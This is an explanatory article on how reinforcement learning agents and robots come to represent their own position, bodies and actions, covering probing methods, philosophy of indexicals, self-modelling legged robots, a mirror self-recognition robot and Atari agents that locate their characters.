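# Self-location and body self-models in reinforcement learning agents and robots

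## What it means for a trained agent to represent itself

Robots and software agents that learn by trial and error sometimes acquire information about themselves, such as where they are, what shape their bodies have, what their actions do, and how long they have been running. A self-model is a learned model that predicts an agent's own body, its motion, or the results of its actions. Self-location is an agent's information about where it is. Engineers have deliberately built both into machines, but both have also appeared in networks that nobody designed to hold them, and those cases are harder to interpret. None of this requires the agent to be conscious or to have a concept of itself.

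### Agents, observations and memory

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) describes an episode as starting with the environment in some initial state. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward. This repeats until the environment reaches a terminal state, and then a new episode begins. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. It is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase total reward. A textbook by Bista (2026), *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes the field more broadly as a framework for making sequential decisions with delayed consequences and limited information.

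The limited information is what matters here. Picture a corridor of ten identical cells, numbered 1 to 10 from left to right, and an agent that faces right and sees only whether a wall stands directly in front of it. It sees the wall from cell 10 and nothing from anywhere else. This is partial observability: the current observation does not reveal everything the agent needs. The best it can do is assign a probability to each state the world might be in, given everything it has seen and done so far. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, calls this the belief state and writes it as

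$$b_t = p(w_t \mid h_t), \qquad h_t = (o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $h_t$ is the history of observations $o$ and actions $a$. In the corridor the sums are easy. Drop the agent in a random cell. If it sees no wall, cell 10 is out, and cells 1 to 9 get a probability of 1/9 each. If it steps right and still sees no wall, only cells 2 to 9 remain, at 1/8 each. After eight such steps it must be in cell 9. The agent has pinned down its position without passing a single landmark, purely by combining its own movements with the absence of a wall.

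Exact belief states are infeasible to compute in all but small environments, so deep reinforcement learning approximates them. A recurrent network, such as the long-established LSTM or GRU, carries a vector of numbers, its recurrent state, from one time step to the next, and computes each new vector from the old one and the latest input. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) uses the word "memory" only for this vector. Designers don't specify what the vector should contain. If it holds information about the agent's position, that may be because the information helped the agent earn reward, or for some less interesting reason.

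A forward model predicts the result of an action, for example that a step right from cell 4 leads to cell 5. An inverse model infers the action from its result, for example that an agent that moved from cell 4 to cell 5 stepped right. The inverse problem does not always have a unique answer, since an agent that remains in cell 10 may have pushed against the wall or stood still. Both kinds of model describe the agent as well as the world, because the result of a motor command depends on the body that carries it out.

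### Five things to know about oneself

One of six identical four-legged robots in a warehouse with an overhead camera might represent several kinds of facts about itself. It could represent its position, such as two metres from the door, and facts about its body, such as the length of a foreleg or the current angle of a knee, which it senses through proprioception (the sensing of one's own joints). It could also represent the effects of its actions, such as how far a given command lifts that leg, and the time, such as forty seconds into a sixty-second trial. Finally, it could represent that its commands move the third robot from the left in the camera picture.

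An agent can have one of these kinds of self-representation without the others. A robot can have an excellent model of its legs and no information about where it is. A navigation agent in a simulated maze may represent its position but have hardly any body to model, since the simulator treats it as a point that turns and steps. An agent that controls the only figure on a screen never has to work out which figure is its own. Evidence for one kind is therefore not evidence for the others, and saying only that an agent "has a self-model" makes them easy to confuse.

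### Three ahead, or cell four

The agent is in cell 4 of the corridor and sees a goal in cell 7. The egocentric description, "the goal is three cells ahead," is relative to the agent. The allocentric description, "I am in cell 4 and the goal is in cell 7," is relative to the world.

Either description can guide action. With the egocentric description, the policy steps forward as long as the number is above zero and subtracts one after each step. Nothing in that procedure represents the agent. The allocentric description has two numbers, one of which is the agent's position. The policy takes the difference, 7 − 4 = 3, steps forward, and adds one to the agent's position after each step.

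The two agents walk to the goal in exactly the same way, so we can tell them apart only by changing the task. Suppose the goal jumps to cell 2, out of sight, and a signal announces the new cell number. The allocentric agent subtracts its own cell number from the goal's, gets 2 − 4 = −2, and turns round. The egocentric agent cannot do this subtraction because it represents only that the goal is "three ahead", not its own cell number.

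There is a trap here for anyone who goes looking for position inside a network. If the goal always sits in cell 7, then position equals seven minus distance, and a researcher will recover position perfectly from an agent that carries only distance. Moving the goal around helps, but less than one might hope. Let position $p$ and goal $g$ be independent draws, each with variance $V$. The distance $d = g - p$ then has variance $2V$ and covariance $-V$ with position, so the best straight-line prediction of position from distance explains

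$$\frac{V^2}{V \cdot 2V} = \frac{1}{2}$$

of the variance in position. Half of the agent's position appears to be in there, although the agent has no term for it.

### Messy shoppers and ignorant gods

Philosophers reached the same distinction separately. *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) describes how its author, John Perry, followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. All along he believed, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe that *he* was making a mess. No other description can replace "I" in explaining why he stopped. Even "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. An indexical is a word like "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who says it, where and when. Perry calls an indexical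 essential when replacing it ruins the explanation of what someone did. The same is true of "now". A professor who has believed all morning that a meeting starts at noon gets up to go only when he believes that it starts now.

Perry uses the term "locating beliefs" for beliefs about where one is, when it is and who one is. Three of the robot's five items are of this kind: its position, the time, and which body is its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) notes that philosophers use "self-location" for much more than place.

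David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every proposition that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god he is, so what they lack is not knowledge of a proposition. Lewis concludes that all belief is the self-ascription of properties: to believe that one is at cell four is to ascribe to oneself the property of being there. He calls such attitudes *de se*. Perry instead keeps ordinary propositions but separates what a person believes from the state the person is in when believing it, and he explains action by the state. This account fits neural networks rather well. If one trained policy is copied into two robots, each three cells short of its own goal, both will have the same internal state and take the same step, though each state concerns a different robot.

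Action needs something first-personal, but it does not follow that action needs a term for oneself. In a later essay, "Thought without Representation" (1986), Perry imagined an isolated people, the Z-landers, who never travel and have no name for the place where they live. When one of them remarks that it is raining, the others fetch umbrellas. The remark is about Z-land, but nothing in it stands for Z-land or needs to, because no other place is ever in question. The egocentric agent in the corridor is in a similar position. Its internal state represents something as three ahead without representing whom it is ahead of, and does not need to, because that state drives only one set of wheels.

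The arrangement fails once there is more than one candidate for the self. When Perry adds mirrors to his supermarket, he sees the messy shopper's reflection, correctly believes that the man is making a mess, and speeds up to catch him, not realizing that he is looking at himself. The same problem arises if we put a second agent in the corridor and give both agents the view from above, with A at cell 4 and B at cell 8. This is a small version of the gods' predicament. The view is complete, but a policy cannot use it to choose a step until something links A or B to its own motors. For this reason, designers of games in which an agent must find itself on the screen treat the self, roughly, as the figure that the player's own actions move.

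By Lewis's standard, "three ahead" is already *de se* if the egocentric agent has beliefs at all, because having a goal three cells ahead is a property that some inhabitants of a world have and others lack. A stricter standard would require a separate term for the agent, which the network can compare with its terms for other things. Critics complain that Lewis never explains what self-ascription is, and others doubt that indexicals are essential, a dispute that *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (Perry, 2022) revisits. Experiments can establish whether a network carries its own position as a separate quantity and whether its behaviour depends on that quantity. These questions are more tractable than the philosophical dispute, which experiments on networks will not settle.

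### Reading a quantity out of a network

The usual instrument is a probe, a small model trained to read a stated quantity out of another network's internal activity. One runs the agent for many episodes and records its recurrent state $z_t$ at every step, together with the true value $y_t$ of the quantity, which the simulator supplies. Then one fits a straight-line prediction,

$$\hat{y}_t = w \cdot z_t + b$$

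choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The first part penalises errors. The second, which makes this a "ridge" probe, penalises large weights so that the probe does not fit chance patterns in the sample. For a yes-or-no quantity, a logistic probe turns the same weighted sum into a probability. The probes are kept simple because a powerful one might compute the agent's position from scattered clues, and its success would then not show that the agent had computed it. However, as Malegaonkar and colleagues point out, a linear probe gives only a lower bound on the information present.

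*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) shows the method on a drone. Its ridge probes take the LSTM state of the policy that flies the drone, and the drone's own motion is among their targets. After rescaling each target to unit variance, the score is

$$\mathcal{D} = 1 - \mathrm{RMSE}^2$$

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error. Perfect decoding gives 1, and guessing the average every time gives about 0. (The egocentric agent in the corridor, with its moving goal, would score 0.5 for "position".) The probes learn from runs with 250 random seeds and face a test on 250 others. It is important to separate whole runs in this way. Consecutive steps of one episode are close to being copies of each other, so a probe that trained on step 40 would find step 41 suspiciously easy.

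A low probe score is also ambiguous. After an operator overrides the drone's policy and then returns control, a probe fitted to uninterrupted flights may do worse because the network has either lost the information or now encodes it differently. The drone experiment therefore also includes separate probes fitted to the interrupted flights.

### What an untrained network already gives away

A high probe score does not by itself show that training taught the network to represent the quantity. The quantity may be visible in the current observation, in which case memory contributed nothing. Fitting the same probe to the raw observation tests for this. The probe may also be fitting noise, which can be tested by shuffling the labels and fitting it again. Or the quantity may be decodable from any network with memory, trained or not, which can be tested by fitting the probe to a copy of the network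 whose weights are still random.

The last check can completely change how a result is read. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested whether a bonus reward for exploring makes an agent's recurrent state carry more of the information its task requires. In one of their tasks, the agent starts near an object, such as a key or a ball, walks down a corridor, and must pick the matching object at a T-junction. It sees only a three-by-three patch of cells. They replayed 200 episodes, split the data by episode, and fitted a logistic probe for the identity of the first object. The scores below are AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

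| Input to the probe | AUC for the object's identity |
| --- | --- |
| Recurrent state, shuffled labels | about 0.50 |
| Current observation only | 0.53 |
| State of the LSTM agent, trained without the bonus | 0.876 |
| State of the GRU agent, trained without the bonus | 0.928 |
| State of a recurrent cell with random weights | 0.94–1.00 |

The baseline in the bottom row leaves no sign that training added anything, although 0.928 against 0.53 would otherwise look like a clear case of learned memory. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the result to reservoir behaviour, in which random recurrent weights mix every input into the state and a probe fitted afterwards can decode the traces that remain. They had preregistered a prediction that the bonus would raise decodability in this task, but had to mark it as untestable because the baseline left no room for a rise. There were only two training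 runs per condition, so the individual figures are rough, but the problem does not depend on small differences in them.

*Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) raises the same problem in a different way, by freezing the recurrent part of an agent's network while training the rest. The agent receives a single bit, then a long run of blank observations, and must report the bit at the end. The longest delay at which a GRU succeeded every time was 128 steps, whether it was frozen or trained. A frozen LRU, a newer recurrent design, reached 256 steps, and a trained one reached 512. Evidently a policy, and not just a probe, can use the state of a recurrent network that was never trained.

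A remembered cue is different from a position, but I see no reason why an untrained network couldn't also hold information about the agent. If the network receives the agent's last action as input, its state will presumably retain some trace of recent moves, and position is the sum of those moves. Elapsed time could be even easier to decode if the state of a random network drifts steadily away from its starting value.

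A chance-level score on a control does not always show that training created the code a probe reads. *ELMUR* (2025) describes an agent that uses an external memory to recall which of three colours a cube had. Probes on the memory score about 33% before the agent has seen anything, and succeed after the first update. This is good evidence that the probes read the colour from the memory, but it doesn't show whether training created the code, because the comparison is with an empty memory and not with an untrained network that has seen the cube.

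### From decodable to used

Even when no baseline explains a probe's score, the score does not show that the agent uses the information. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that probe accuracy does not by itself identify the causal mechanism at work in the network. In the T-junction task, probes identified the object from the GRU and LSTM agents' states with scores of 0.928 and 0.876, yet the agents chose at the junction no better than chance in all ten training runs of each. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) contains a similar case outside reinforcement learning, with models that store pairs and must return a value when they receive its key. The unsuccessful standard models returned the right value about 3% to 14% of the time. A probe on their memory recovered it 52.3% of the time, but only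 5.2% of the time when using the wrong key, which suggests that much of the information was in memory but the models had not learned to retrieve it.

Behaviour can also change while decodability barely changes. In a second task from Malegaonkar and colleagues, the agent must discover an invisible path. The exploration bonus raised one architecture's success rate from 0.17 to about 0.62, but the probe's AUC for whether a tile lay on the path changed by only 0.016.

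To show that an agent uses a quantity, one has to change the quantity and watch what the agent does. The probe itself suggests how. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector for position, the edit

$$z' = z + (p' - p)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

shifts the probe's reading by exactly $p' - p$ and leaves every direction at right angles to $w$ alone. Take the corridor agent at cell 4, with its goal at cell 7, and write "seven" into its state. If the policy steers by that number, the agent should stop where it is, as though it had arrived. If it carries on to the goal, the policy was not relying on what the probe found, however high the score. Other interventions erase the quantity, or transplant a whole recurrent state from an episode in which the agent stood somewhere else.

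In these experiments, an edit can push the network's state into a region it never visits in normal running. If the agent then behaves erratically, this shows only that the edit disrupted the network. The obvious control is a random edit of the same size. It also helps to predict a specific behavior, because an agent stopping at cell 4 as predicted is much better evidence than a drop in reward. A null result is weaker evidence than it seems, since the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

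### Built in or emergent, decodable or used

Any claim that an agent represents itself raises two questions, and the first is where the representation came from. It is built in if engineers supplied a module, label or training signal for it, and emergent if training on a task produced it without any of these. If a network receives extra training to predict its own position, its representation of position is built in, even though nobody coded it by hand, because engineers supplied the training signal. Random wiring in an untrained network can also provide information about the agent, which is neither built in nor emergent in these senses. To call a representation emergent, one therefore needs to show that the trained network does better than the untrained one.

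Whether an agent uses a representation of itself is a separate question from whether that representation was built in or learned. Information is decodable if a probe can recover it, and the agent uses it if changing it changes what the agent does. An engineer can install a position module that the policy ignores, and a network trained only to reach a goal might learn to track its own position and steer by it. A probe score alone can't establish the second case. Researchers also need to compare the network with an untrained one, to test whether training produced the representation, and to alter the representation, to test whether the network uses it.

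## Robots that inferred their own bodies by moving, 2006–2015

Engineers had to program a sense of the body into most robots, according to Yong (2008) in *Robo-starfish learns about itself and adapts to injuries*. Before 2006, they usually wrote a mathematical model of how a robot's parts moved together, and the robot used that model to plan its actions. Software could tune the numbers in the model, but it handled changes to the body plan, such as a missing limb, poorly.

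Damage made a robot's hand-written body model wrong. Engineers could prepare for damage with spare parts, extra sensors and a contingency plan for each failure they foresaw, or they could let the robot learn to move again by trial and error, which required no body model but took many trials. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (Koos, Cully and Mouret, 2013) cites a damaged snake-like robot that needed about 600 trials over ten hours, and a four-legged robot with a broken leg that needed about 670 over two hours. In Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured*, the computer scientist Josh Bongard objected that a planetary rover making so many attempts might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

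### Fifteen guesses about one body

Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, working at Cornell University, built a four-legged robot that inferred its own structure from a handful of movements. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. Each joint also had an angle sensor, but the program used these only to check that the joint had reached the angle it was sent to. All the evidence about the body's shape came from how the main body tilted. The procedure ran as follows:

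1. The robot performs a random action and records the tilt.
2. A search program produces 15 candidate self-models, each a small physics simulation of a possible body, and adjusts them to reproduce the tilts recorded so far.
3. The program looks for a new action on which the 15 candidates disagree most about the resulting tilt.
4. The robot performs that action, and the program returns to step 2 with one more observation.

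Step 3 is the important one. An action for which every candidate predicts the same tilt can't help to choose between them, whatever happens. If seven candidates predict a lean to the left and eight a lean to the right, the result will count against about half of them. When Koos and colleagues later wrote their own version, they measured disagreement as variance, which for 15 candidates means choosing

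$$a^* = \arg\max_a \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15}\big(\hat{s}_i(a)-\bar{s}(a)\big)^2$$

where $\hat{s}_i(a)$ is the tilt that candidate $i$ predicts for action $a$ and $\bar{s}(a)$ is the average prediction. Bongard compared the process to natural selection, since the candidates that fit the evidence multiply and the others die off.

After 16 cycles, the program used the most accurate candidate model to find a sequence of movements that carried the simulated body forward, then ran that sequence on the real robot. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The program resumed modelling from its best model so far, found that the leg had shortened, and planned a new gait.

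To test whether choosing the actions mattered, the team compared the full method with two variants that used random actions. One performed all 16 actions before building its models. The other alternated between acting and modelling, as the full method does. All three methods used the same number of physical actions and similar amounts of computing (roughly 250,000 to 300,000 simulated trials of candidate models), and each ran 30 times before the damage and 30 times after.

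| | Random actions, then modelling | Random actions, alternating | Chosen actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that found the right arrangement of limbs | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Mean model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Mean error in the damaged leg's length | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

The gap in the first row, 13 against 8 in 30 runs, could easily be chance. The errors are stronger evidence. After damage, the chosen actions cut the error by more than half, and the results varied far less from run to run (a standard deviation of 0.55 cm, against about 3 cm for the other two). Alternating did little by itself, so the benefit came from the choice of action.

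Even so, 17 of the 30 runs with chosen actions ended with the wrong body plan. The robot can't detect this directly, because it can't compare its model with its body. It can measure how much its candidate models disagree, and across the 30 runs this disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.425 with the model's true error. Disagreement is therefore a useful but imprecise signal, presumably because all 15 candidates can share the same mistake. The researchers used it to choose which run's model to use for walking. One run took only 16 physical actions, but the 30 runs they chose from took 480, not far below the roughly 600 in the trial-and-error experiments. The robot's efficiency is more impressive in the repair after damage, which started from a good model and came close to the right leg length in a typical run.

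To test the model, the team used it to search for a walking gait 30 times, then ran all 30 results on the robot, alongside 30 random behaviours. The planned gaits moved the robot forward, while the random behaviours showed no such trend. The distances differed from the model's predictions, which the researchers attributed to friction and to symmetrical postures from which the robot could tip either way.

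### What the engineers supplied

Yong writes that the robot could work out its structure by itself, which is true within limits the engineers set. They supplied the physics simulator and the space of possible bodies, which contained every flat arrangement of eight limbs in chains or branching trees. After the damage, they narrowed that space so that the program kept the arrangement it had already inferred and could only rescale the limbs. It then had to find which limb had changed and by how much. In the terms of the previous section, this self-model is built in, and the robot uses it, because a revised model led to a different gait.

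The team considered neural networks, which they thought more biologically plausible, and gave two reasons for preferring explicit simulations. A person can check a simulated body by looking at it, whereas the correctness of a network's body model would be hard to assess. The other reason concerns the gait. The robot sensed only tilt, and a network trained to predict tilt has no prediction of distance by which to score a way of walking. A physics simulation computes distance anyway. (Learned neural body models came later, including one for a robotic arm that Columbia Engineering describes.)

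### Nico and the mirror

The four-legged robot's tilt sensors measured only the body that carried them, so it never had to work out which body was its own, but a robot with a camera does. *Self Detection In Robots* takes its approach from developmental psychology, where one account traces an infant's sense of self to the regular pairing of its actions with their outcomes. The robot learns the typical delay between its motor commands and the motion it sees, then uses that delay to classify what moves as "self" or "other". In *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency*, Kevin Gold and Brian Scassellati of Yale University had also started with delays, using the time between a robot's action and the visible reaction to pick out self-generated motion, including motion in a mirror.

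Their next method replaced the delay with a comparison of three hypotheses about each thing the robot sees. Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, tested it on Nico, a humanoid upper body with the proportions of a one-year-old, and they returned to the approach in a journal article in 2009. About nine times a second, the program notes whether Nico's motors are running ($\Phi_t$) and whether a given object is moving ($M_t$). If the object is inanimate, it appears to move only at random, with a fixed probability $P(r)$. If it is Nico, its motion depends on the motors, and the likelihood of everything seen so far is

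$$\lambda_{\text{self}} = \prod_t P(M_t \mid \Phi_t).$$

If the object is someone else, the same probabilities apply, but the motors are that person's and Nico has no access to them. The program must therefore estimate from the motion whether the other agent is active. Each new observation multiplies the likelihood by

$$\sum_{\Phi_{t+1}} P(M_{t+1}\mid \Phi_{t+1}) \sum_{\Phi_t} P(\Phi_{t+1}\mid \Phi_t)\,P(\Phi_t)$$

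where $P(\Phi_t)$ is the current estimate of the other agent's state. The model of other people is thus a copy of Nico's model of itself with the motor readings removed.

Nico learned three probabilities by watching its arm for four minutes without a mirror or labels, while students sometimes passed in the hall. Each probability started at 0.5. The probability of seeing motion settled at about 0.73 when the motors ran and 0.11 when they did not, and the probability of random motion settled at about 0.02.

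The program uses these numbers to classify objects as "inanimate", "self" or "other". It starts with a probability of 0.8 for "inanimate" and 0.1 each for "self" and "other". If an object moves while Nico's motors are running, "inanimate" scores 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 and "self" scores 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.073. "Other" scores 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.11) = 0.042, assuming an even chance that the other agent is active. Dividing each score by the total gives a probability of about 56% for "self" and 32% for "other" after one observation.

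The timing of starts and stops distinguishes the "self" hypothesis from the "other" hypothesis. Nico's arm swept for about a second in every five, so in its own record an agent at rest starts moving in about one observation in 36, and a moving agent stops in about one in nine. The "self" hypothesis predicts both moments from the motor readings. Under "other", they match the motor readings only by coincidence, so each matching gesture lowers the likelihood of "other" relative to "self" by a factor of roughly 36 × 9 = 324.

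The robot's behaviour fits that estimate. With the learned values frozen, Nico classified its mirror image as "self" after one complete movement of its arm. It classified Gold as an "animate other" within seconds, while he sat, drank water or juggled. Both results held in all 20 repetitions, each with four new minutes of learning.

The test had a single human subject, who wasn't trying to fool the robot. The program records only whether an object moves, not how, so it would presumably classify a person who started and stopped exactly with Nico as Nico. It also tracked only things that had moved, so it could classify the arm but not the rest of the body. Nico did not take the full mirror test that psychologists give to animals, in which the subject must use its reflection to reach for a mark on its own head. Gold and Scassellati concluded that recognising oneself in a mirror need not involve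 any social understanding. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*, Scassellati called the method "this dumb simple algorithm." The method does link a body in view to the robot's own motors, but the engineers built in the category of "self" and training supplied only the probabilities.

### Recovering with an outdated body model

Koos and colleagues doubted that a damaged robot should revise its body model at all. They argued that the four-legged robot's method puts effort into modeling parts of the body that may not matter for the task, and that a gait planned in simulation may fail on the real robot even when the model is accurate. Their algorithm, T-Resilience, keeps a hand-made simulation of the intact robot. It tests a few gaits on the damaged robot and compares the distance covered with the distance predicted. It uses the differences to learn to predict, from a gait's pattern of foot contacts,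 whether that gait will fail on the real robot. It then searches for gaits that are fast in simulation and likely to work in reality. If a leg is broken, gaits that rely on it score badly, even though the program doesn't represent the leg as broken.

T-Resilience took 25 physical tests and about 20 minutes on a six-legged robot with 18 motors. Koos and colleagues' version of the self-modelling method took 250 minutes and found no working gait in any of the three damage conditions where they tried it. This is not conclusive evidence against self-models, because each condition had only five runs and the method also did poorly on the undamaged robot, where T-Resilience's gaits were 6 to 19 times better. Koos and colleagues attributed most of that failure to the gap between simulation and reality, which has little to do with diagnosing damage.

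Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, which *Nature* published in 2015, moved nearly all the work to before the damage. Over two weeks of computing, their program simulated 40 million gaits of an intact six-legged robot. It sorted them by how much of the time each leg touched the ground and kept the fastest of each kind. The result was a map of about 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each. When the robot slows down, it tries a promising gait, measures the speed and corrects the map:

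$$\mu(x) = m(x) + \mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{K}^{-1}(\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{m})$$

Here $m(x)$ is the map's original prediction for gait $x$, and $\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{m}$ lists the differences between the measured and predicted speeds of the gaits tested so far. The terms $\mathbf{k}$ and $\mathbf{K}$ spread each correction to similar gaits and hardly at all to dissimilar ones, so a single failed test lowers the predicted speeds of many similar gaits. The search stops once a tested gait reaches 90% of the highest speed in the updated predictions.

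The robot recovered in a median of 66 seconds and eight trials when one leg was shortened, unpowered or missing, or when two legs were missing. It then walked at 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with about 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait with the same damage. The four-legged robot had paused for 20 minutes between movements, so 16 cycles took more than five hours.

Both methods start from a simulation of the robot's body that engineers wrote. In simulated tests, Cully and colleagues found that the simulation's predictions improved the results. After 17 trials, the full method reached 0.26 metres per second, a search of the same map without the predicted speeds reached 0.20, and a search with no map found no working gait. The corrected map is a self-model in the sense used here, since it is learned and predicts the results of the robot's own actions, but neither method produces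 a revised description of the robot's limbs.

That omission is harmless as long as the robot has a stored behaviour that still works after the damage. T-Resilience struggled when the robot lost a hind leg, because about half of the test gaits tipped it over, and its results were not reliably better than those of a simple local search. Cully and colleagues also tested a robotic arm with 14 kinds of damage. In two of them, the map didn't contain the movements the arm needed, and it reached its target only 60% and 80% of the time. *A Study of the Efficacy of Generative Flow Networks for Robotics and Machine Fault-Adaptation* (2025) adds that the map of gaits for one six-legged robot doesn't generalise to other robots.

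An updated body model should also help when the task changes after the damage, because a planner can use it to search for movements that nobody stored in advance. However, all three legged-robot experiments tested only forward walking. For damage as severe as the lost hind leg, Koos and colleagues suggested running the 2006 procedure to identify the new body, then using T-Resilience to find gaits that the revised model predicts correctly.

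## Game-playing agents that must find themselves on the screen, 2012–2023

Nico could compare its motor readings with whatever moved in front of its camera. A program that plays a video game must also identify what it controls, but its body is much simpler. In *Freeway*, a game for the Atari 2600 console, the player moves a chicken across lanes of traffic. The program receives the screen as a grid of 160 by 210 pixels, in which the chicken and the cars are all small patches of colour. The chicken can be identified as the player's own only because it responds to the joystick.

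A program can play well without solving this problem. If the chicken always looks the same, training can produce a policy that pushes up whenever there is a gap above that patch of the screen, without needing to represent the patch as its own. Researchers first made agents find their characters because knowing a character's position helps an agent learn to play.

### Pixels that depend on the joystick

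Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, took their central idea from developmental psychology. Contingency awareness is the recognition that one's own actions affect some of what one will observe next, and psychologists widely believe that children acquire it in early infancy. For a game, the idea has an exact definition. Let $h$ be everything the agent has seen and done so far, and let $o^a_{x,y}(h)$ be the colour that the pixel at $(x,y)$ will have next if the agent takes action $a$. The contingent region is

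$$C(h) = \{(x,y) : o^{a}_{x,y}(h) \neq o^{a'}_{x,y}(h) \text{ for some actions } a, a'\}.$$

In *Freeway*, the region includes the chicken's pixels, because pushing up and doing nothing lead to different pictures of the chicken. It excludes the cars' pixels, which change in the same way whatever the player does.

The definition compares the results of different actions taken from the same moment, but a player sees the result of only one. Bellemare and his co-authors therefore saved the game in an emulator, tried an action, restored the game and tried another. They used the results to train a simple classifier for each game. It uses the colours around a five-by-five block of pixels in the current and previous frames to predict whether the block is contingent.

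The classifier's accuracy averaged 96.9% over 51 games, but only 39.6% of the blocks it flagged were contingent, and it flagged only 57.3% of the contingent blocks. In a single game with these averages, about 2.4% of the screen would be contingent, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be 97.6% accurate. Bellemare and colleagues attribute the errors to the coarse blocks, which blur the region's edges. They also report that the classifier found the area around the character in every game that had one. A tracking program then combined the flags over time, on the assumption that characters move smoothly, and placed the character in one cell of a ten-by-ten grid.

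The learning agent used this position to interpret the rest of the screen. Its original inputs recorded which colours appeared in which parts of the picture. The extended version had a separate copy of each input for each of the 100 possible positions, so the agent could learn that a car in the third lane matters only when the chicken is about to enter that lane. On 46 games not used in the design, the extended inputs gave clearly higher scores in 17 and lower scores in 7. With another set of original inputs, the counts were 22 and 6. The character's position therefore seems to help, but part of the gain may come from having 100 times as many inputs, and no control experiment used the position of another object instead.

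The contingent region also includes more than the character, so what an agent controls is evidence about which body is its own but is not the same as that body. The region includes the player's bullets, and in *Asterix* the agent's actions changed the icons that show the remaining lives, which disrupted the tracking. In games where the background scrolls as the character moves, the player controls much of the screen.

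### Guessing the last action

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found the character without saving and restoring the game. Their attentive dynamics model is an inverse model. It receives two consecutive frames and predicts which action the agent took between them. In *Freeway*, the cars' movements are useless for this and the chicken's are very informative, so a model that must base its prediction on a small part of the screen will come to rely on the part with the chicken. It works in four steps:

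1. A neural network turns each frame into a nine-by-nine grid of cells, with a list of features for each cell.
2. For each cell $(i,j)$, a small network uses the features and their change since the last frame to score every possible action. Call these scores $e_t(i,j)$.
3. Another small network gives each cell a weight $\alpha_t(i,j)$. The weights add up to 1, and many are exactly zero.
4. The model adds up the weighted scores and turns them into a probability for each action:

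$$p(\hat a_{t-1} \mid s_{t-1}, s_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{i,j} \alpha_t(i,j)\, e_t(i,j)\Big)$$

Training compares the prediction with the action the agent took, so nobody has to label the character. The cell with the largest weight is the estimate of the character's location.

The method has trouble when actions have no effect, as when the character in *Montezuma's Revenge* is in the middle of a jump. The two frames then contain no evidence about the action. Choi and colleagues added a term to the training objective that spreads the weights out when the model cannot predict the action, and another that trains each cell to predict the action separately. (Later researchers used frames several steps apart, in the multi-step inverse models that belong with learned world models.)

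In four games, the team compared the model's estimates of the character's location with the true location in the console's memory. The estimates were typically off by one or two cells, where one cell is a ninth of the screen's width. If the character were equally likely to be anywhere, always guessing the centre of the grid would be off by about 3.4 cells on average, so the model does locate the character, but coarsely.

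### Exploring by place

*Montezuma's Revenge* is notoriously hard for reinforcement learning because points are rare. The player must reach a key in the first room to score at all, and an agent that acts at random hardly ever does. Choi's team therefore paid the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places:

$$r^+ = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y,c,R)}}$$

Here $N$ counts visits, including the current one, to the same combination of estimated location $(x,y)$, scene type $c$ (roughly, which room) and score so far $R$. The agent earns a tenth as much for the hundredth visit as for the first. Including the score makes the first room worth exploring again once the agent has the key and needs to find a door.

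The table gives average scores over three training runs with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Bonus | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | 574 | 0 |
| For unfamiliar pictures | 412 | 276 | 31 |
| For unfamiliar places, using the estimated location | 6,635 | 5,316 | 204 |
| For unfamiliar places, using the true location | 6,600 | 24,296 | 1,100 |

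With PPO, another standard algorithm, and five times as much training, the bonus raised the score in *Montezuma's Revenge* from 29 to 11,618. A rough location was as good as the true one in that game, but in the other two games the true location gave scores about five times higher. Location alone does not explain the large gap between the second and third rows, because the place-based bonus also depended on the room and the score. An agent does not have to find its character to do well in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar observations without singling out any character, achieved a similar score at about the same time.

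Engineers built in this self-location. The policy chose its actions from the last four frames, and the estimated location affected it only by changing the rewards given during training.

A further limitation is that the weights $\alpha_t$ depend only on how each cell looks in the current frame. Over millions of frames, the model learns what the object controlled by the joystick looks like, and then finds it by appearance. This probably explains why the error rose each time the agent reached a new room and fell again with practice. The 2012 classifier also relied on appearance, using only colours. If a game contained two identical chickens, with only one of them controlled by the joystick, neither method would have much basis for choosing between them.

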